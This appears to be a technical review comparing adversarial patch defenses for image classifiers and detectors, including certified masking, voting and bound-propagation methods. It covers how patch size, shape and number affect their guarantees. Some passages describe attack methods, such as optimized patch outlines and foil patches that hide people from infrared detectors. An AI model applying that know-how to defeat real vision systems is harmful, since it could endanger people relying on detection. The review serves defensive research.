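One of IBCD's assumptions is that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image, or 112×112 pixels on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues argue that a larger patch could hide many objects completely, and that existing certified defenses can hardly handle one anyway. The assumption seems reasonable, but it still sets a maximum patch size, though a much larger one than the usual 2%. A defender who accepts it could also set up PatchCleanser for 112×112-pixel patches from the start and certify 20.5% of ImageNet images. IBCD improves on this only if the defender can trust its smaller estimates of the patch size.

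A patch above the limit can also disable the defense completely. If no mask hides it, the classifier may output the same wrong label under every mask in step 2. The algorithm then returns a size of 0 and treats the attacked image as clean.

Even below the limit, the theorem covers only some images, because it requires two-mask correctness at the mask sizes used in the search, including the largest. At a stride of 40 pixels, masks must be 151 pixels wide for one of them to cover a 112-pixel patch wherever it is, and two such masks can hide 79% of the image. Probably no more than about a fifth of ImageNet images would meet the requirement at that size, given PatchCleanser's 20.5% with 130-pixel masks. Yang and colleagues chose their large strides to have enough certified images to test, so the estimates in the table presumably come from unusually favorable images.

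The other assumption is that the patch misleads the classifier whenever even one of its pixels is visible. A mask smaller than the patch can then never restore the correct label by itself, so it can't pass the check with that label. Yang and colleagues present this as preparing for the strongest possible attack. Such a patch is the worst case for a classifier but the easiest case for estimating the size, because its edges can be located exactly.

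Suppose instead that a 50×50 patch works only when at least 60% of it is visible. A 40×40 mask placed inside the patch hides 64% of it, so the classifier predicts the correct label again. Adding a second mask can only hide more of the patch, so if the rest of the image is easy to recognize, all the two-mask predictions agree. The algorithm then treats the mask as at least as large as the patch and tries a smaller one. A 32×32 mask still hides 41% of the patch and passes, while a 31×31 mask hides 38% and fails. With a fine enough search, the estimate would be 32 pixels. PatchCleanser's masks for a 32-pixel patch fail to cover a 50-pixel patch in 74% of its possible positions.

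Real patches probably behave more like this one than like the patch in the theorem. In McCoyd and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, small patches succeeded much less often than larger ones, even though the attack optimized the small patches for their size. A leftover strip of a larger patch should usually be weaker still. Yang and colleagues could not have found this problem in their experiments with IBCD, because they simulated a patch that always misleads the model once any of its pixels is exposed, rather than optimizing real patches.

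An attack can still fail when the estimate is too small. In the example, one of PatchCleanser's larger masks covers everything the 32×32 mask covered, and hiding even more of a fragile patch will usually leave the correct label in place. But the attacker controls the pixels that remain visible and can search for content that loses its effect under the small masks and regains it under the larger ones. Without full coverage, the defense has no certificate against this, even if nobody finds a working attack.

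### Masking half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) doesn't estimate the patch size. It defends object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object in an image, against hiding attacks. In these attacks, a patch makes the detector miss an object such as a pedestrian.

The defender draws $k$ evenly spaced vertical lines and $k$ horizontal ones across the image. For each line, the defender masks everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this with the other side masked. With the default of 30 lines in each direction, this produces 120 masked images. If a patch is to the right of a pedestrian, masking everything to the right of a line between them hides the patch but not the pedestrian. If the patch is on the pedestrian, a line beside the patch may still leave enough of the person to detect. The defender does not need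 to know the patch's size, shape or location.

The defense then combines the boxes from the masked images with those from the original. It drops a masked-image box if a box with the same label from the original image covers more than a fraction $\tau$ of it (60% by default), because the two probably show the same object. It groups the remaining boxes and adds one box per group to the output. Detecting the object in one masked image can be enough to add a box, because the defense does not take a vote.

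An attacker could try to exploit the filter by creating a box in the original image that causes the defense to drop a correct one. Suppose the detector finds box $b_m$ in a masked image without adversarial pixels, and the object's true box is $b_{gt}$. A box that removes $b_m$ must cover more than $\tau|b_m|$ of its area, and at most $|b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$ of that can be outside the object. Since the attacker's box itself stays in the output, the output is certain to contain a box that covers more than this share of the object:

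$$\frac{\tau|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

The certificate requires this value to exceed a threshold $T$. In the main tests, $T$ is 0, so detecting any part of the object counts. The guarantee covers only missed objects and doesn't stop an attacker from adding false ones.

Half-image masks would not work in PatchCleanser. Masking both sides of the same line leaves a blank image, so no image could have two-mask correctness. They suit object detection better because the defense can report an object that appears in only one of the masked images.

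Because the masks are so large, the defense has no sharp limit on patch size like the one in PatchCleanser. A slightly larger patch may cross another line, but a line a little farther away still separates it from part of the scene. Xiang and colleagues used the same 30 lines to test patches covering 1% to 10% of the image. Certified recall, the share of true objects with a certificate, barely changed for patches that didn't touch the object and declined gradually for patches on top of it.

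The share of objects the defense can certify depends greatly on where the patch is. With the detector YOLOR on VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of objects, it certified 58.9% of objects against a 1% square patch far from the object, 46.7% against one close to it and 18.0% against one over it. The 18.0% figure applies if the patch can be anywhere. Against elongated rectangles of the same area placed over the object, the defense certified between 16.8% and 21.3% of objects. On the harder COCO benchmark, where almost half of the objects are smaller than the 1% patch, it certified 15.5% against square patches over the object. The defense reduced average precision on clean images by only about one percentage point.

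All these certified figures depend on a stated patch size. The certification procedure takes the region set $\mathcal{R}$ as an input and checks, for each region, whether some mask hides the whole region and still leaves a box that meets the condition above. The object is certified only if every region has such a mask. Xiang and colleagues therefore limit the term "patch-agnostic" to running the defense. They call patch-agnostic certification impossible because "we cannot certify robustness against an unknown/unbounded attack capability."

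The defense still needs to know the number of patches. If there is one patch on each side of a pedestrian, any half-image mask that hides both will usually hide the pedestrian too. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined masks from a set of 40 in pairs. They tested this on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, and reported certified recalls of 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over it. An image of 600×1000 pixels has more than $10^{11}$ pairs of patch locations, so they checked only one in 2,500. A certificate has to hold for every location, so these figures are upper estimates of what a full check would certify.

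Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, describe the two-patch version as computationally demanding and, unlike the original, not patch-agnostic. They also note that even the original requires the defender to tune the detector's confidence threshold. The dependence on a single patch showed in the tests of another defense, *DisPatch* (2025), where most images contained several patches and ObjectSeeker gave much weaker protection.

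### Blurring influential regions

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal et al., 2025) assumes that a successful patch must strongly activate some of the features that the classifier relies on most. The defense uses CRAFT, an existing method for explaining image classifiers. For each class, CRAFT breaks the network's internal activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, called concepts, and ranks them by their effect on the prediction. For every image, the defense takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active, without trying to decide whether the image contains a patch.

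The tests used a ResNet-50 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Accuracy under attack is measured only on images for which the patch had fooled the undefended classifier.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| PatchCleanser, with fewer masks | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |

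Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that their defense, concept-based masking, outperforms PatchCleanser, but they had reduced PatchCleanser's masks from six to three, presumably per axis. For a 2% patch, this would widen each mask from 64 to 96 pixels, so each would hide 18% of the image instead of 8%. With the usual 36 masks and a similar network, Xiang and colleagues certified 96.4%, 94.4% and 93.5% of Imagenette images at the three patch sizes. These figures are close to those for concept-based masking, but they hold against every possible patch of the given size, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues measured accuracy against patches designed without regard to their defense. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defense might manipulate the concepts, and leave that test to future work.

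Mehrotra and colleagues also assume that the patch is much smaller than the image, and the defender sets how much to blur. Blurring two concepts at 5% each covers at most about a tenth of the image, so a larger patch would always stay partly visible. When the defense blurred only 1% of pixels per concept, accuracy under attack was 61.8% for 1% patches and 52.1% for 3% patches. At 5% per concept this decline disappeared, but the tests included no patches larger than 3%.

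Results for FNC, an earlier defense for object detectors that also does not take the patch size as input, suggest that this gap matters. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested FNC with patches on people, scaling each patch to the person's size in the image. The researchers increased the patch's side length by up to 50% but kept its resolution at 300×300 pixels, so larger patches did not give the attacker more pixel values to choose. FNC's protection vanished as the patches grew.

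### Running without a size

"Patch-agnostic" therefore describes how a defense runs. In that sense, derandomized smoothing was already patch-agnostic, since its votes don't depend on patch size. The advantage over PatchCleanser is that a wrong guess about the size doesn't invalidate every certificate. The same voting system or set of lines can also give a certified result for each patch size the defender wants to consider.

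No defense could make that curve flat. Suppose an attacker may cover either the left or the right half of an image. The attacker could then make the same picture from a dog photograph or a cat photograph, by replacing the right half of the dog photograph with that of the cat photograph, or the left half of the cat photograph with that of the dog photograph. A classifier certified to recover the correct label for both photographs would have to return both "dog" and "cat" for this picture. Against patches this large, a defense can therefore certify images from only one class, however it chooses its masks or counts its votes. An alarm could still flag the joined picture, but it would not help against a patch that covers the whole image, because the attacker could replace the dog photograph with the clean cat photograph.

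## Squares, rectangles and irregular shapes

A 22×22 square and a strip of 2×224 pixels each cover about 1% of a 224×224 image, but they are not equally hard to defend against. A rectangular mask has to contain the patch's whole bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it. If a square sticker is tilted by 45 degrees, its bounding box has twice the sticker's area. In a voting defense with $b \times b$ blocks, a patch of height $h$ and width $w$ touches

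$$(h+b-1)(w+b-1) = hw + (b-1)(h+w) + (b-1)^2$$

blocks. For a fixed area $hw$, this number grows with $h+w$, which is smallest for a square. Among rectangles of a given area, the standard square is therefore the easiest one for block voting to withstand. With column bands only the width matters, so a low, wide patch does far more damage than a tall, narrow one.

### Every rectangle of one percent

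Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to defend against an attacker who can use any upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image, or 502 pixels. The attacker can choose among thousands of combinations of height and width, and only a rectangle the size of the whole image contains them all. But every allowed patch fits inside at least one of six smaller rectangles.

The proof is by cases on the patch's height. If a patch is between 13 and 23 pixels high, its width is at most 502/13, which is less than 39, so it fits inside a 23×38 rectangle. The other cases work the same way. The last two columns of the table use PatchCleanser's rule for mask sizes, assuming the usual six mask positions per axis.

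| Patch height | Greatest width | Covering rectangle (height × width) | Mask | Share of image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5×224 | 41×224 | 18% |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12×83 | 47×106 | 10% |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23×38 | 56×69 | 8% |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39×20 | 69×54 | 7% |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84×12 | 107×47 | 10% |
| 85–224 | 5 | 224×5 | 224×41 | 18% |

The defender puts the masks for all six rectangles into one set and runs double masking as before. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 random images from each dataset.

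| Dataset | Clean, 1% square | Clean, any 1% rectangle | Certified, 1% square | Certified, any 1% rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 99.6% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 85.4% | 68.2% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 92.6% | 82.6% |

On ImageNet, allowing all rectangles lowers certified accuracy by 18 percentage points, far more than the sampling error with 500 images. Long strips probably cause most of the drop, since two of their masks can hide 37% of the image, compared with 12% for the masks against a 1% square. The resulting accuracy is close to the 46.1% that PatchCleanser certifies against a 64×64 square, which has eight times the area. Clean accuracy rose slightly on two datasets because, according to Xiang and colleagues, a wrong minority label is less likely to survive the second round when there are more masks.

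Some of the loss comes from limited computation. The mask sizes in the table would require 156 masks, so certifying an image would take 12,246 predictions instead of 666. Doubling the number of positions for the long strips would shrink their masks from 41 pixels to 23 but add mask pairs to check.

The certificate also covers irregular patches if their bounding box has at most 502 pixels. It doesn't cover a 22×22 sticker tilted by 45 degrees, because its bounding box is about 31×31 and doesn't fit inside any of the six rectangles.

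### One model for many rectangles

BagCert, the voting defense by Metzen and Yatsura, runs a network once over the whole image. Each output of the network depends only on a small window of pixels, its receptive field. At every output location the network gives each class a score of 0 or 1, and BagCert predicts the class with the highest total. A patch in region $r$ can change scores only at the locations $R(r)$ whose windows overlap $r$.

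Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the true label's score at location $(i,j)$ minus a rival's score, so it is 1, 0 or −1. In the worst case, the attacker turns every affected location into −1. The image is certified if, for every rival and every allowed region,

$$\sum_{(i,j) \notin R(r)} \Delta_{i,j} > |R(r)|$$

Levine and Feizi's condition requires a total lead of more than twice the largest $|R(r)|$, as if every affected location had originally supported the true label. Metzen and Yatsura's condition uses the actual scores, so the attacker gains nothing at locations that already counted against the true label. This change raised certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image. It also helps when the region set mixes shapes, because the defender can check each region with its own $|R(r)|$ instead of using the largest one for all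 of them.

Metzen and Yatsura say their training targets patches of varying size and aspect ratio, but the loss contains no explicit shapes. They assume that the number of affected locations is equally likely to be any value from zero to a chosen maximum, and the loss rewards a larger lead for the correct class up to a corresponding limit. Training therefore does not distinguish between a square and a strip that affect the same number of locations.

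The CIFAR-10 tests of BagCert used 24-pixel rectangles. With 7×7 windows, a 4×6 patch affects 10 × 12 = 120 of the 1,024 locations, while a 1×24 patch affects 7 × 30 = 210. A single BagCert model still certified at least 40% of images at every aspect ratio, compared with 60% against a 5×5 square.

The certified accuracy of derandomized smoothing with column bands fell to nearly 0% for patches 12 or 24 pixels wide. A 24-pixel-wide patch touches at least 24 of the 32 bands, however narrow they are. With bands four pixels wide, a 12-pixel-wide patch touches 15, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 30 of the 32 votes to be certified.

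Metzen and Yatsura therefore don't regard column smoothing, or the version of PatchGuard built on it, as a general patch defense. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the column-based version certified 57.7% of images against 5×5 squares, while the version that uses small square windows certified 47.3%. A defender who tested only squares would choose the column-based version, even though a wide strip defeats it.

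### Recomputing the certificate for another shape

The defense by Chiang and colleagues uses neither masks nor votes. For each patch position, it lets every pixel inside the patch range over the interval from 0 to 1 and holds the other pixels fixed. It then calculates how far each value in the network could move. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $\rho$, a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $d$ has outputs between

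$$Wc + d - |W|\rho \quad \text{and} \quad Wc + d + |W|\rho$$

The defense lets each pixel under the patch take any allowed value and computes the resulting bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer. It certifies an image if, for every patch position, the lowest possible score of the true label is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label. The patch's shape only determines which pixels can vary, so the defender can compute a new certificate for any stated outline. However, the network was trained to keep these bounds tight for squares.

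Chiang and colleagues tested how well networks trained with square patches generalize to other shapes. Each shape had as many pixels as the square, except some rectangles, which had slightly more. For rectangles, the table gives the worst result among those tested.

| Dataset and pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
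| MNIST, 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

They call the transfer surprisingly good, which is fair for the diamonds and parallelograms, although both are compact and overlap heavily with a square of the same area. Certified accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits fell by almost half against a 25-pixel line. Such a line nearly spans the 28-pixel-wide image and may resemble a pen stroke, which could explain why lines did so much more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

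Each column gives the share of images certified against an attacker limited to that shape. An attacker who can choose among the shapes needs only one of them to work, so the share of images certified against all of them is at most the lowest figure in the row.

Chiang and colleagues also tested a certificate that does not depend on the patch's shape. If the attacker can change any $k$ pixels, each output of the first layer can change by at most the sum of its $k$ largest absolute weights. With $k=10$, or about 1% of the image, this certified 86.8% of MNIST images and 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images. An earlier defense by Levine and Feizi against scattered pixels certified 45.0% on CIFAR-10. These certificates cover ten-pixel patches of any shape, but a straight line of ten pixels spans less than a third of the width of a 32×32 image.

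### A thin diagonal line

At higher resolution, a patch can cross the whole image and still have a tiny area. A line two pixels wide from the top left corner of a 224×224 image to the bottom right has 447 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, about as many as a 21×21 square. The table compares the line with other patches of nearly the same area, using 19-pixel column bands and, as an example of block voting, 32×32 blocks.

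| Patch | Bounding box | Bands touched | Blocks touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21×21 square | 0.9% of the image | 39 of 224 | 5% |
| Vertical line | 0.9% | 20 of 224 | 15% |
| Horizontal line | 0.9% | 224 of 224 | 15% |
| Diagonal line | 100% | 224 of 224 | 29% |

With column bands, the attacker controls every vote, so no lead is large enough. Row bands would fail in the same way, though they handle the horizontal line easily.

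Blocks are more robust to a diagonal line. A $b \times b$ block touches the diagonal only if its row and column positions are close together, which is true of about $2b/224$ of all blocks. With 32×32 blocks, the winning class needs a lead of 57% of the votes, compared with 11% for the square. Some images may have such a lead. With 56×56 blocks, the line touches half of them, and certification becomes impossible. A network like BagCert with 17-pixel windows would be more robust still, since the line would affect only about 15% of its output locations. Metzen and Yatsura did not test diagonal lines, so the number of images that would be certified is unknown.

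A rectangular PatchCleanser mask can hide the whole line only by hiding the whole image. The 64-pixel masks for a 2% square hide at most 28% of the line, and the masks in the six-rectangle set hide no more than that. Neither set gives any certificate against this patch.

The covering property doesn't require rectangular masks. If the defender knew that the line would run at 45 degrees, a dozen diagonal bands could cover every position, each hiding no more of the image than a mask for a horizontal strip does. But the attacker can choose the angle. By a rough count, covering every straight line two pixels wide with bands 41 pixels across would take between 350 and 400 masks. That makes around 70,000 pairs, some of which would hide about 45% of the image. Lines that bend would need more masks.

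A limit of 1% on a patch's area therefore means little without a limit on its shape. A thin line still may not fool a good classifier. Printing adversarial detail two pixels wide would be hard, and the line has to cross the whole camera image, although a strip of tape across a traffic sign would nearly do so if the image were tightly cropped to the sign.

### Outlines drawn with rays

Attackers have mostly explored more compact irregular patches. *Shape Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAPatch, which optimizes the patch's outline together with its pixel values. The outline starts as a circle around a fixed center, from which 36 rays extend at equal angles. Straight edges connect the ends of neighboring rays, so the ray lengths determine the shape.

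To adjust these lengths with gradients, the attacker needs a smooth test of whether a pixel is inside. Suppose pixel $C$ lies between two neighboring rays from the center $O$, and the line from $O$ through $C$ meets the outer edge at $D$. The pixel is inside if $|CO|/|DO| < 1$. Chen and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{\tanh(-100(x-1)) + 1}{2}, \qquad x = \frac{|CO|}{|DO|}$$

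which is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside, but changes continuously across the edge. Each step of the attack updates both the pixel values and the ray lengths. If the patch exceeds its area limit, a penalty pushes it to shrink. After 70 of the 100 steps, the attack fixes the outline and adjusts only the pixels.

Chen and colleagues compared DAPatch with three attacks that use fixed square or circular patches, including Brown and colleagues' method. All the attacks ran for the same number of steps on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended models classified correctly, with patches at fixed random locations. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models.

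| Area limit | ResNet-152, best fixed shape | ResNet-152, DAPatch | Vision transformer, best fixed shape | Vision transformer, DAPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| 1% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 77.2% | 80.9% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| 3% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

DAPatch's patches were also smaller than the limit, averaging about 0.41% of the image in the first row and 1.7% in the third. The gain was substantial for very small patches and disappeared at 3%, where a square already succeeded almost every time. On traffic signs, the gain was less than two points at every size. The locations were fixed, so the tests don't show how much of the gain would remain if the attacker could also move a square to its best position.

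In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues made every patch plain white and optimized only the outline. With a 3% limit on ResNet-152, the optimized shapes succeeded on 23.6% of images, compared with 3.3% for a white circle and 1.3% for a white square. The circle and square had nothing left to optimize, so the comparison is between an attack and simple obstruction. It still shows that an outline can mislead a classifier without adversarial texture.

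The effect also isn't simply due to hiding more of the object. In the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues filled in the indentations of each white shape to get its convex hull. The hulls covered 5.7% of the image on average, more than twice as much as the original shapes, but succeeded on only 5.0% of images.

These hulls also show that the area of a spiky patch understates how much space it spans. With a 1% limit, the white shapes covered about 0.8% of the image, but their hulls covered around 2%. Any rectangle around such a shape is at least as large as its hull, so a typical shape would not fit inside the 1% square that a defender might plan for.

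In physical tests, Chen and colleagues printed patches covering 5% of the image and placed them next to everyday objects. Without a patch, the classifier got 16% of 50 photos wrong. With DAPatch the error rate was 60%, compared with 44% and 34% for two attacks with fixed shapes, though the gap between 60% and 44% is only eight photos. DAPatch's error rate fell to between 40% and 44% when the camera was moved 30 degrees to either side, probably because the change of angle distorts the patch's outline.

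### Fourier curves and infrared cameras

Shape matters most when the attacker can't control texture. A thermal camera records heat, so a colored print has little effect on it. But insulating material on a person's clothing appears as a cold, dark area whose outline the attacker can choose.

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, cut such patches to make detectors miss people. They point out that outlines drawn with rays from one center are limited to star-shaped patches, in which a straight line from the center to any point on the edge stays inside the patch. A hook or a crescent wrapped around its center is impossible. Following a 2025 paper by largely the same group, they describe the outline as a closed curve in the complex plane:

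$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k e^{ikt}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi$$

The coefficient $c_0$ sets the position, $c_1$ and $c_{-1}$ make an ellipse, and the remaining coefficients add progressively finer detail. With the default $K=6$, thirteen complex numbers define the whole patch.

To turn the curve into a patch, the attack calculates how many times it winds around each pixel $q$. If $(u,v)$ is the vector from $q$ to the point $F(t)$, this winding number is

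$$W(q) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \frac{u\,v' - v\,u'}{u^2+v^2}\,dt$$

The winding number is 0 outside the curve and 1 or −1 inside a simple loop. Gradients from the detector can pass through this calculation to the curve's coefficients. The attack lowers the detector's confidence in the person while penalizing large patches and jagged edges.

On infrared images of about 120 pedestrians, the Fourier shapes beat three earlier shape attacks, including outlines drawn with rays, on the detector YOLOv3. The patches covered an average of 11.7% of the rectangle around the person. All attacks were tested on the same pedestrians and detector, but the final patch areas differed, and the ray-based attack had 500 optimization steps while the Fourier attack had up to 1,000. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the whole method than for Fourier curves themselves.

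Success also depends on the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a person. One of the earlier attacks succeeded about 95% of the time with a threshold of 0.8, but only 10% at 0.6. For their physical test, Yong and colleagues cut a shape from aluminum-foil insulation and had a person carry it while walking toward the camera.

| Distance | Missed at threshold 0.5 | Missed at threshold 0.3 | Missed at threshold 0.1 |
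|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The patch works well at a distance and poorly up close, where more of the person is visible. At long range it probably covers little enough of the image to fit inside the square a certified defense usually assumes. Its irregular outline is a problem for defenses trained on particular shapes or designed to look for them.

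To test one such defense, Yong and colleagues trained YOLOv3 for one additional epoch (a single pass through the training data) on images of people with rectangles, triangles, ellipses, stars and polygons placed over their bodies. New Fourier shapes optimized against the retrained detector still fooled it. Training on Fourier shapes instead made it more resistant. One epoch is little training, but the result suggests that training on a variety of simple shapes is not enough to prepare a detector for an optimized outline.

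### Evidence in favor of squares

Contrary to what these attacks suggest, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) found in *BadPatch* that a square patch had a higher attack success rate than an irregular patch of equal area on 10 of 11 detectors, by up to 6.2 percentage points. They tested both patches on images of people and concluded that effective irregular patches are harder to design.

However, Wang and colleagues filled both patches with random noise and optimized neither the contents nor the outline. A plain grey square did about as well as the noise on most detectors, so the test mainly measured how much a blank obstruction disrupts detection. The test shows that an arbitrary irregular outline gives the attacker no advantage, but it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that an optimized outline helps when the patch is very small.

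Chen and colleagues' own tests against defenses are stronger evidence that shape matters little in practice. The table gives attack success rates with an area limit of 2%.

| Defense and model | No attack | Best fixed shape | DAPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing, ResNet-152 | 3.7% | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| Digital watermarking, ResNet-152 | 10.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 24.8% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
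| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 7.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

The first two defenses fail against patches of any shape. The two certified defenses held up about equally well against squares, circles and deformed patches, even though their usual certificates don't cover most irregular outlines with this area. These attacks optimized the outline for its effect on the classifier, rather than to touch as many bands as possible or extend beyond every mask, the cases in which the proofs are weakest.

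## More than one patch

An attacker can put three stickers on a traffic sign almost as easily as one. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues misled a traffic-sign classifier with small black and white stickers on a stop sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tests one or two plain stickers, put in the same place on every sign. Most certified defenses nevertheless assume there is only one patch. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that most recent empirical defenses could in principle handle several patches per object, but that their developers didn't test this.

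*PatchGuard* describes treating several patches as one larger patch as the most straightforward approach, but notes that this larger region becomes too big when the patches are far apart. Two 22×22 stickers 20 pixels apart fit inside a 64×64 square, and PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch of that size. If the stickers are in opposite corners of the image, the only square that contains both is the whole image.

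### Pairs of masks

PatchCleanser can instead give each patch its own mask. If 36 masks are enough to hide one patch wherever it is, then for any two patches, some pair of those masks hides both. The defender lists all the pairs and treats each pair as a single mask with two parts. The double-masking algorithm and its proof then work as before. For $K$ patches, Xiang and colleagues use every combination of $K$ masks. Because the algorithm applies two of these combinations at once, the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every combination of $2K$ of the original masks.

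A set of 36 masks contains 630 distinct pairs. Certifying an image against two patches takes 66,675 predictions, about 100 times the 666 needed for a single patch. Of these, 58,905 use four different masks, and in the other 7,770 the two pairs share one or both masks. For three patches, there are 7,140 triples and almost two million combinations of six masks.

Ordinary use also gets slower. The first round of masking, which is usually enough for a clean image, requires 630 predictions instead of 36. At the speed of the most accurate single-patch setting, this round would take around 12 seconds instead of 0.7.

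Using fewer masks would reduce the computation, but each mask would have to be wider. The table shows the results of applying PatchCleanser's rule for mask sizes to two 22×22 patches, each covering about 1% of a 224×224 image.

| Masks | Mask width (pixels) | First-round predictions | Predictions to certify | Hidden by four masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89 | 36 | 246 | 63% |
| 16 | 72 | 120 | 2,500 | 41% |
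| 36 | 55 | 630 | 66,675 | 24% |

If the masks cover every position of one patch, pairs of masks cover every position of two, so the defender doesn't have to list the more than 800 million possible combinations of positions. ObjectSeeker's certificate lacks this shortcut, so its two-patch trial checked only a sample of the location pairs.

### Two small squares against one large one

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against two 1% squares on 500 random images from each dataset and compared the results with those for one 2% square. The table also includes their results for one 1% square. All figures are certified accuracies.

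| Dataset | One 1% square | One 2% square | Two 1% squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 96.6% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.2% | 76.6% |

Doubling the area of a single square lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5 percentage points, while adding the same area as a separate patch lowers it by more than 22. On CIFAR-10, the losses are 1.4 and 16 points. Clean accuracy is again much less sensitive. On Imagenette and CIFAR-10, it is only 0.4 points lower for two small squares than for one large one. Xiang and colleagues stress that their two-patch results are still much better than those of earlier defenses against one 2% square, the best of which certified 26.0% of ImageNet images.

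Splitting the area helps the attacker because the masks have to be much larger than the patches. With 36 masks, a mask for a 2% square is 64 pixels wide, and two of them hide at most 16% of the image. A mask for a 1% square is still 55 pixels wide, and the classifier has to tolerate four of them, which can hide 24%.

The arrangement of the masks seems to matter as well as their area. PatchCleanser certifies about as many ImageNet images against one 64×64 square as against two 1% squares, although the two masks for the larger square can hide 32% of the image and the four masks for the smaller squares hide less. The four masks presumably reduce certification as much because they can cover several distinctive parts of an object at once.

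Attacks also provide some evidence that location can matter more than area. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tries patches at every point of a 112×112 grid and measures the share of correctly classified images for which at least one location changes the label. For one patch, the share was 84% at 50×50 pixels, 79% at 25×25 and 69% at 10×10. For another, it was 94%, 82% and 71%. Cutting the area by a factor of 25 lowered the share by only 15 to 23 percentage points, as long as the attacker could pick the best location. These results suggest that an attacker with a fixed total area could do better by covering two weak spots than one, but the tests used one patch at a time, so they don't show how much a second patch adds.

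### Votes against several patches

In a voting defense, each patch can change up to $\Delta$ votes, so $K$ patches can change up to $K\Delta$. Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, prove the voting condition in a general form: if no allowed attack can change more than $m$ votes, a lead of more than $2m$ is safe. With $m = K\Delta$, the condition becomes

$$n_c(x) > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'}(x) + 2K\Delta$$

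The table applies this to 224×224 images with 19-pixel-wide column bands and 32×32-pixel patches, for which $\Delta = 50$. The last column assumes that all other votes go to a single rival.

| Patches | Bands touched | Lead must exceed | Votes needed out of 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 163 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 213 |
| 3 | 150 | 300 | Impossible |

Three 32-pixel patches that touch separate bands control two thirds of the votes, so even a unanimous vote on the clean image is not enough for a certificate. With two such patches, a certificate is possible in theory, but 95% of the bands must vote for the right label. The two patches together cover 4% of the image, whereas a single patch would have to be 82 pixels wide and cover 13% to require the same 95%.

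This count assumes that the patches are far enough apart horizontally. Patches stacked vertically touch the same bands, so seven 32-pixel patches that fill a column from top to bottom affect no more bands than one patch does. Since the attacker chooses the arrangement, this doesn't help the defender unless something in the scene forces the patches to line up vertically.

Splitting a fixed area helps against votes too. If the attacker divides an area $A$ into $K$ equal squares, each has sides of length $\sqrt{A/K}$, and together they touch up to

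$$K\left(\sqrt{A/K} + b - 1\right) = \sqrt{KA} + K(b-1)$$

bands of width $b$. Both terms grow with $K$. For 19-pixel bands, one 32×32 patch touches 50 bands, while two 22×22 patches, which have slightly less area in total, touch 80.

Voting on blocks can tolerate more patches. With 32×32 blocks, one 32-pixel patch touches 7.9% of all blocks, so certificates against up to six such patches are possible in theory. But a certificate against six would require the winning label to lead by 95% of all votes. Most ImageNet images did not reach even the 45% lead that Salman and colleagues needed against one 2% patch.

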